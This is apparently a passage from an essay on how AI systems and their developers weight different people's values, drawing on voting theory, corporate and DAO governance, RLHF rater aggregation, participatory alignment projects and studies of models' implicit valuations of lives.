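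An AI could instead weight people unequally when working out the facts and equally when combining what they want. CEV would remove the main reason for giving extra weight to people who already know more, at least if the extrapolation works.

### Knowledge and authority

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He argues that just as defendants have a right not to be convicted by jurors who ignored the evidence, citizens have a right not to be governed by incompetent voters. Under one of his proposals, everyone would vote, give some facts about themselves and take a short quiz. Officials would then estimate how the public would have voted if everyone had got full marks. This resembles CEV more than Mill's plan, though it relies on the informed people in each social group to stand in for the rest of that group.

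David Estlund, another philosopher, accepts that some people know more about politics than others. He replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which treatment is best without having the right to force it on a patient. Estlund thinks political authority has to rest on grounds that all reasonable people could accept, and that reasonable people would disagree about who is wise. A test for extra votes might also favour a social group whose biases do more harm than its knowledge does good.

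A defender of Brennan could answer that majorities also impose their will on people, and that a quiz on basic facts is less contentious than a ranking of people by wisdom. But people with power can abuse even a simple test. Southern US states used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, with white officials deciding who had passed. Parties negotiating over an AI would have good reason to fear similar abuse, since whoever wrote the test would influence how much weight each person received.

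*Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (Manfredi, 2026) proposes a scheme meant to avoid giving that power to officials. Participants write multiple-choice questions about the issue and review one another's. Each participant then answers questions they neither wrote nor reviewed, and their score determines their weight on that issue alone. A minimum score ensures that nobody's weight is zero.

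Manfredi proves that giving more weight to more competent people raises the average margin in favour of the right answer. For example, if half the voters are right 70% of the time and half are right 50% of the time, equal weights give an average margin of 20 percentage points. Weights of 1.5 and 0.5 raise it to 30. Unequal weights can also make results more variable, so this doesn't guarantee that the group will be right more often. In calculations for 501 voters, the group usually was right more often with unequal weights, and the gains were largest where the average voter was right about half the time.

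One version of the method uses a modified log-odds formula that can give negative weight to people who did much better than chance. On a test of ten questions with four options each, where a wrong answer loses a third of a point, someone with six right answers scores 6 − 4/3, or about 47% of the maximum. Because this is below half, their vote counts slightly against the option they chose, even though someone guessing at random would average only 2.5 right answers. Manfredi notes that scores below half can produce negative weights and offers simpler versions that avoid them.

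The analysis leaves out strategic behaviour. A faction could write questions that its own members find easy and give its rivals' questions poor reviews. Manfredi also says that greater accuracy does not by itself justify unequal influence.

### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for expertise when people's interests conflict, because knowing more doesn't give someone the right to speak for others, and experts can still influence a vote by persuading people. They argue that power should be proportional to stakes, meaning how much a decision affects each person's interests. This would explain why residents decide local matters and why each person decides alone what to believe. They accept equal votes in national elections because citizens' stakes there are roughly equal.

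Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a similar rule with an example. Three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. Equal votes defeat all three proposals two to one, while votes weighted by stakes pass all three, so each person gets their way on the proposal that matters most to them.

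Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if people vote for their own interests, and each vote is weighted by what the voter stands to gain or lose, the option with the higher total of interests wins. In the earlier example with three plans, A and B each preferred X to Z by 10 points, and C preferred Z to X by 100. If these numbers measure their real interests, Z wins by 100 to 20, as it does in the raw sum.

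Weighting votes by stake can therefore be equivalent to weighting persons equally in a sum, because the numbers being added already include each person's stake and nobody needs an extra weight. On this reading, the principle is compatible with equal weighting of persons, but it conflicts with one vote each and with any normalisation that removes real differences in what people have at stake.

The theorem also allows for extra concern for the badly off. Suppose the choice is between raising a poor person's well-being from 1 to 4 and raising a rich person's from 100 to 110. The rich person has more at stake, 10 points compared with 3. If stakes are instead measured as differences between the square roots of well-being, the poor person has 1 at stake and the rich person about 0.49.

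Someone has to choose between these measures. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that measuring stakes requires a theory of justice, so people who disagree about justice will disagree about the weights. The stakes also have to be measured separately for every pair of options. The principle of weighting votes by stakes can support very different systems, and they point out that old property qualifications rested partly on the belief that politics concerned only taxpayers.

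Angell and Huseby deny that having more money at stake means having more at stake. A billionaire with an investment in a factory may have less to lose than a small group of poor people whose way of life depends on the site. But Angell and Huseby accept that some rich people would get more influence overall because they have interests in more decisions. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would prevent this by giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Their proposal is closer to normalisation, since caring about more things would not increase anyone's total.

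People's stakes in a decision to launch a superintelligence might be nearly equal. An investor could lose her fortune, but both she and a farmer with no savings could lose their lives. The investor can still claim extra weight because she paid for the system. The better performers in the bargaining experiments made a similar claim, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle does not support arguments from contribution.

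### How shareholders came to vote by shares

The historian Colleen Dunlavy has argued that many early companies treated shareholders somewhat like citizens, by giving each person one vote or limiting the votes of large holders. The charter of the first Bank of the United States, from 1791, used a sliding scale:

| Shares held | Votes | Votes per 100 shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 |
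| 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 30 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3 |

Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the bank, thought that one vote per share would let a few large shareholders take control too easily, and that one vote per person would give large shareholders too little weight. The economic historian Eric Hilt found that early New York companies used various voting rules, including one vote per share. One vote per share became the usual rule in the United States during the nineteenth century, and later in much of Europe.

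Limits on large shareholders' votes were easy to evade. In the 1760s, anyone with £500 of stock in Britain's East India Company had one vote, however much more they owned. Rival factions divided their stock among friends to create extra voters, much as someone might copy digital minds. Parliament responded in 1767 by making people hold stock for six months before they could vote. With one vote per share, nobody gains votes by dividing their holdings, since 100 shares carry 100 votes whether one person owns them or 100 people do.

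Companies also needed large sums from people who could invest elsewhere. Someone putting in half the capital would be reluctant to accept one vote among thousands, while a small shareholder who disliked the result could sell. Cooperatives still usually give each member one vote, but their members are mostly customers or workers. These organizations often struggle to raise money from outsiders.

### Votes by token

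Some online organisations use a purer form of share voting. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. Members usually get votes in proportion to the digital tokens they hold, which anyone can buy. This system does not need proof of personhood, because opening a second account does not give a member more tokens.

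Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) collected 3,383 proposals from eight large DAOs for *DAO-AI*. They cite earlier research showing that turnout is often well below 10% and that a few large token holders dominate the results. Low turnout is unsurprising, since small holders can hardly affect a vote and can sell their tokens if it goes badly.

Token voting also assumes that someone with many votes has much to lose from a bad decision. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency and used it to gain more than two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a DAO that ran a digital currency. The attacker passed a proposal transferring Beanstalk's money to themselves and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The two-thirds requirement did not prevent the attack, because anyone who could borrow enough could meet it.

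### Open share ownership for AGI

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The companies would have stronger internal checks than usual and follow government safety rules, and the host government would promise not to seize them. Foreign rivals could invest in an AGI project instead of racing against it. Bostrom hopes powerful people who owned shares would defend everyone's property rights to protect their own.

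The model is close to how AI companies already work. Bostrom sees this as an advantage because established property law may be more reliable than an institution invented for the purpose. In a later preface, he says that he proposed the model to make comparison easier and does not have "a very high level of conviction in it".

He defends the model as less unequal than a project owned by the US government. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If Americans shared control of a national project equally and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For worldwide stock ownership he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. Both figures are very far from 0, the value under equal weighting. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, so if votes followed wealth, the average person in that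 group would have nearly 100 times as many votes as the average person outside it.

The voting rules could make this worse. Bostrom suggests that different classes of share could carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, with the 1,000-vote class reserved for founders and other key parties. He offers these numbers only as an illustration. But if founders held 1% of all shares, each carrying 1,000 votes, and every other share carried one vote, the founders would have 91% of the votes.

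Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, but says they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives. He adds that governments or charities could buy shares on their behalf. He intends the model mainly for the period before superintelligence. Its shareholders might still choose a superintelligence's values, and so decide how much everyone else counts afterwards.

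### Strikes, armies and capital

One explanation for the difference between countries and companies is that governments need their people, while companies need capital. A government that asks men to risk their lives in a war will find it hard to justify giving them a third as many votes as a landlord. Belgium's 1919 reform fits this explanation well, especially because it gave votes to soldiers' mothers and widows.

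Conscription alone did not bring equal votes, though. Prussia conscripted men throughout the years of its three-class system and won two major wars without giving them equal votes. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and kept second votes until 1948. In Belgium, a strike in 1893 won workers the vote, but two later strikes failed to win them equal votes. Governments seem to have abolished unequal votes most readily when they needed mass support and could no longer rely on force. Britain abolished its second votes more quietly, after nearly everyone had gained an ordinary vote.

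Shareholders accept unequal votes partly because they can easily sell their shares. Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that being able to leave can replace a vote when leaving is hard, as it often is for people who would have to quit their jobs. Leaving the reach of a superintelligence might be impossible, so the usual justification for unequal shareholder votes would not apply. But the companies building one depend much more on investors, chips and electricity than on mass armies or millions of workers. Most people would therefore have less bargaining power than small shareholders, and would be no more able to leave than citizens are.

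Equal votes can be hard to repeal once they decide who governs, because a politician who wants to repeal them has to win votes from the people who would lose influence. Prussia's king was able to end equal voting in 1849 because he had the army and did not need the voters' consent. People who want a superintelligence to give everyone equal weight would have the best chance of getting that while the economy still depends on their work and a general strike could stop it.

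## How people are weighted in AI systems today

Developers of today's AI systems collect judgements from paid workers, volunteers and survey participants, and use software to combine them. This gives each person's values a weight that can often be worked out, although very few of these people ever bargained over it.

### One comparison, one vote

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. An algorithm turns the raters' choices into scores, and the developer trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. According to Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, most systems calculate the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater's choice between answers A and B depends on the gap between their scores:

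chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(sB − sA))

The standard method pools all the raters' comparisons and fits a single set of scores to them (Baharav, Boehmer et al., 2026, *The End Justifies the Mean*). If every comparison counts the same, a person's weight is roughly proportional to the number of comparisons they supply.

Suppose Rosa, a full-time rater, compares a cautious answer with a frank one 60 times and always picks the cautious one. Four occasional raters make 10 comparisons each and always pick the frank one. The cautious answer wins 60 of the 100 comparisons, so the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

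Training then magnifies this gap. Developers commonly penalise a model for straying from its original behaviour, and under the usual penalty, the best the model can do is to multiply the odds of one answer over another by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, a typical setting, the odds become about 58 to 1:

| What counts the same | Rosa's weight | Score gap in favour of caution | Cautious answers after training |
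|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| Every person | 20% | −1.39 | about 1 in a million |

Four of the five raters prefer frankness, but the model is almost always cautious. Dividing the weight of each comparison by the number its rater made would give the raters equal weight, but the model would then almost always give the answer the larger group prefers, because the training favours whichever answer is ahead. A developer may also have good reasons not to weight raters equally. Someone who made one careless comparison would count as much as someone who made thousands of careful ones, and anyone who opened a second account would double their weight.

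The choices also don't show how strongly a rater feels. A rater who can barely tell two answers apart has the same effect as one who finds the losing answer offensive. Bao and colleagues add that developers filter out examples on which raters disagree. If a developer kept only examples with at least 80% agreement, a 15% minority would look like noise. A question that split raters 70 to 30 would be dropped, so nobody's opinion on it would count.

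The pool of raters can be very small. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons from about 40 contractors. The raters' weights are also unstable, because they change whenever a company hires in a new country or pays for longer shifts, even though no one has amended a rule, much as Prussian voting weights changed with tax payments.

### Anthropic's public constitution

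In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, using an online platform called Polis. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "public constitution" and trained a model on it. Huang and colleagues report that the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The model trained on it showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

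Participants could each vote on as many statements as they liked, but their votes did not count equally. Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and it found two. Its measure of consensus multiplies together the fraction of each group that agrees with a statement. Suppose one group has 800 people and the other has 200:

| Statement | Large group agrees | Small group agrees | Everyone | Consensus score |
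|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.36 |
| Second | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

The second statement ranks higher, although 150 fewer people agree with it. One more supporter in the small group raises that statement's score four times as much as one in the large group. The groups are like states with equal votes in a union, except that the software forms the groups after people have voted. This method protects minorities from a bare majority, but it does so by giving their members extra weight.

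In 2024 Anthropic added only one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

### OpenAI's fourth root

OpenAI's survey had a sequel. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, used the participants' ratings of what a good answer should do or avoid. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria on the scale from −10 to 10, and could write and rate criteria of their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. An answer's score is the sum of the contributions of the criteria it satisfies, divided by the highest score possible for that prompt. Each contribution is:

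average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The fourth root gives criteria with more raters more influence, but with sharply diminishing returns. A criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average rating and a single rater, so each of the 16 has an eighth as much influence through that criterion as the single rater has through theirs. Only the person who wrote in a criterion rated it, so people who wrote one in gained weight.

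By contrast, a shorter version of the data keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen for their high average ratings, and counts them equally. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

The choice between these methods made little difference in a follow-up study with 982 people. The two versions ranked pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time, and with either version, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. For each prompt, though, the study compared only the answer that participants had originally ranked highest and two revisions of it. These answers may have been too similar to reveal a difference between the methods.

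### A food charity that chose unequal votes

Neither company asked participants how much each of them should count, but a much smaller project at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, did. The charity collects surplus food from shops and sends it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. About 20% of these organisations were receiving 70% of the donations, partly because staff chose convenient recipients. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (*WeBuildAI*, 2019) spent a year helping the people involved design an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go.

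The 23 participants came from four groups: the charity's staff, volunteer drivers, donors and receiving organisations. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and software used the answers to build a model of that person's priorities. Participants could also write explicit rules, then choose whichever of the two models represented them better. For each new donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda rule. In a list of three, this rule gives two points to the top choice, one to the second and none to the last.

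The researchers then asked how much each group's votes should count. All but one of the participants they asked wanted the weights to depend on people's roles. They averaged the answers, gave each group that many votes out of 100, and split the votes evenly within the group:

| Group | Votes out of 100 | Main reason participants gave |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | They run the service and know it best |
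| Receiving organisations | 24 | They have to accept the donations |
| Volunteer drivers | 19 | They deal with both donors and recipients |
| Donors | 11 | Their involvement ends when the food leaves |

Each of the three staff members had about 15 votes. If only the 15 people who completed the study voted, each of the two donors had 5.5 votes, more than the 4.8 for each of the five receiving organisations. Assigning weights to groups can easily give individuals weights that nobody intended.

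This is unusually direct evidence against equality as a focal point, because nearly all the people who could have chosen equal votes preferred unequal ones. Thirteen of the 15 ranked the staff highest, and 14, including the donors, ranked donors lowest or tied for lowest. Their reasons combined merit weighting with stake weighting, and people with less weight accepted both.

The study is a limited guide to a bargain over a superintelligence. The participants were volunteers who shared the charity's aims, and almost all of them were white. None of them stood to lose much, and a human dispatcher still made the final decision. The people who ate the food had no votes, although the researchers relied on the receiving organisations to speak for them. The charity's staff had authority because they ran the service and knew it best, and an AI company's employees might claim authority on the same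 grounds. People who feared the staff might have chosen differently.

### A minority's share over many decisions

An algorithm like the charity's makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, so a group that loses once may keep losing. Suppose that 70% of participants want larger organisations to come first, 30% want smaller ones to, and nobody cares about anything else. Majority voting and averaging people's priorities both give everyone equal weight, but both put the larger organisation first every time, so the minority never gets its way. In the averaging case, 0.7 − 0.3 leaves 0.4 in favour of size.

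Baharav and colleagues look for a fixed rule that would give a 30% minority at least 30% agreement over time. They represent each person's priorities as a direction in a space with one dimension for each feature of the options. If the options are spread evenly in all directions, two people whose priorities are θ degrees apart rank a fraction (180 − θ)/180 of pairs of options the same way. The paper's solution, the angular mean, is the direction that minimizes the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's priorities.

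In the example, the two groups' directions are 180 degrees apart. If the rule is t degrees from the majority, the sum is 0.7t² + 0.3(180 − t)², which is smallest when t is 54. The rule then agrees with the majority on 126/180 of pairs, or 70%, and with the minority on 54/180, or 30%. Baharav and colleagues prove that this method gives every group at least its proportional share of agreement, whatever the number of groups and features.

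A rule can agree with a group 30% of the time yet give it less than 30% of what it wants. Both groups in the example care only about size, so a rule can point 54 degrees away from the majority only by giving weight to something neither group cares about, such as street numbers. The rule follows the majority when two organisations differ greatly in size, and the minority tends to win when they are similar. At 54 degrees, the minority's wins account for only about 21% of the total difference in size. The compromise makes more sense when groups care about several things and can each get their way on some of them.

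Another method the paper tests starts with equal weights for everyone and changes them during the ranking. It ranks the options one at a time, and after each choice it reduces a group's weight in proportion to how much that group contributed to the winner's score. This gives every group its share within each list of options, rounded down to a whole number of pairs, which no fixed rule of the first kind can guarantee.

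In practice the choice of rule may not matter much. On real data about food donations, kidney transplants and accidents involving self-driving cars, people's priorities were similar enough that all five rules in the study gave everyone far more than a proportional share. The rules' results diverged only when the researchers increased disagreement by keeping just two features. In the kidney data, averaging then gave the worst-treated person 0.3 times their proportional share, compared with 3.3 times under the angular mean.

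Proportional rules could make equal weighting more stable, since a permanent minority has less reason to leave if it wins some decisions. But these rules need many decisions to work. If a superintelligence has to make one irreversible choice between two options, it can't give a 30% minority 30% of the outcome.

### Weights for expertise and impact

Other researchers doubt that equal weights are the right goal. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat an AI system as a voting rule whose voters are the people it affects. A voting rule is anonymous if it ignores who cast each vote. Bachmann and colleagues question whether anonymity is a sensible requirement for AI, because a system may affect some people much more than others. They also point out that a system that ignores everybody meets the requirement.

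They are more interested in requirements that give everyone real influence, the first being that taking part must never get anyone a worse result. For fairness between groups, they describe proportionality, under which a group with a given percentage of the people, "appropriately weighted", can influence at least that percentage of decisions. They don't specify the weights, but suggest that the right ones may differ between stages of development, such as choosing the training data, setting the objectives and deciding whether to release the system. A deliberative council with expert advisers could set the weights at each stage. The council's members would then need weights too, which is the regress that Baum identified in choosing any rule for combining views.

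*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes a formula for unequally weighting seven groups, including technical experts, industry and affected communities, that would judge how severely an AI system threatens democracy. Each group gets a number based partly on its expertise and partly on how much the system affects it, and its weight is proportional to e raised to that number. The expertise multiplier ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. The impact multiplier ranges from 0.8 to 2 and is highest for affected communities.

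Suppose an affected community scores 0.2 for expertise and 1 for impact, with multipliers of 0.5 and 2. Its total is (0.2 × 0.5) + (1 × 2) = 2.1. If technical experts score 1 for expertise and 0.2 for impact, with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.8, their total is (1 × 1.5) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 1.66. With everything else equal, the community gets e^(2.1 − 1.66), or about 1.55, times the experts' weight. If the groups still cannot agree, the most protective assessment from the affected communities is used.

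The formula ignores the size of the groups, so this favours ordinary people less than it appears to. If the community has 8 million members and there are 8,000 experts, each expert counts about 645 times as much as each community member. The parties would also have to agree on the scores, and an industry group would be unlikely to accept a low score for expertise. Sahoo and Chhawacharia concede that their method may overlook strategic manipulation and that it is unclear how to choose legitimate representatives for a community.

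Stake weighting could also enter through how an AI system is built. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems assembled from models that different people contribute. How much each model adds can be traced, so contributors could get votes in proportion to their contribution. The researchers have not tried this, and they assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

### Models that seem to value people unequally

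Even a developer who wanted equal weights might not get them, because a trained model can have preferences that nobody chose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people in one country or a different number in another. They used the choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, and fitted a line for each country relating utility to the logarithm of the number of lives. If two countries' lines both have a slope of 1 and the first is 2.3 higher, one life in the first country is worth e^2.3, or about 10, in the second.

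By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued lives in Nigeria, Pakistan and India even more. In October 2025 a blogger writing as Arctotherium applied the method to newer models and found that most of them valued lives very differently depending on race, sex and immigration status. One model, Grok 4 Fast, valued the groups almost equally.

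These results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Mazeika and colleagues forced the models to choose, as Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell pointed out in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, it mostly did so. Arctotherium's tests also used forced choices, so the same criticism applies to them. However, a system that allocates scarce medicine would sometimes have to choose rather than give a neutral answer. Nobody has shown that models act on these exchange rates when they do real work.

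Mazeika and colleagues also tried to correct a model's preferences. They simulated an assembly of citizens with profiles based on US census data and trained a small model to match the assembly's choices. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions outside the training data. Even if each simulated citizen's vote counts equally, an assembly drawn from one country gives people elsewhere zero weight.

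Checking whether a model weights people equally is harder than checking its overall accuracy. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example of two equal-sized groups, one in which 80% of people prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two percentages still predicts correctly that half of all people prefer A. An auditor would have to check each group separately, and data about smaller groups is less reliable. Averaging a model's accuracy across countries is also a weighting decision, since it gives Iceland as much weight as India.

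### Who sets the weights

The developer sets the weights. Bachmann and colleagues leave developers out of their list of voters because a developer ultimately decides what the system does with everyone else's votes. Neither Anthropic's experiment nor OpenAI's bound the company that ran it. OpenAI considered participants' preferences alongside its safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the survey could not measure. It also said that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy, which users cannot override.

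Individual users have more control over their own conversations. They can change many defaults, so each person gets something like an equal share of the system to use as they like. This works while people's conversations mostly affect only themselves, but it offers no way to make a shared decision, such as the choice between the forest and the reservoir.

Governments sometimes bind developers. Since 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values", and a 2025 US executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and neutrality. These rules restrict what a model may say without setting how much each person's values count. They also give weight to the values of whoever governs, and China's government is not chosen in competitive elections.

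*AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) notes that OpenAI has called for democratic processes to make key decisions about AI. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects that a handful of executives and officials still make those decisions without political accountability, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. But Americans who want their own government to control AI may not want equal weights, which would give Indians collectively about four times as much influence over it as Americans.

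*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, by the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), proposes something closer to equal weighting of persons. It argues for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of governments and the leading AI companies. If a lottery filled 1,000 seats from the whole world, everyone would have the same chance of a seat, about 1 in 8 million, and India would get roughly 178 seats to America's 42. Independence would protect the assembly from pressure but leave it unable to enforce its decisions. A company could ignore them unless its government regulators or investors insisted that it comply.
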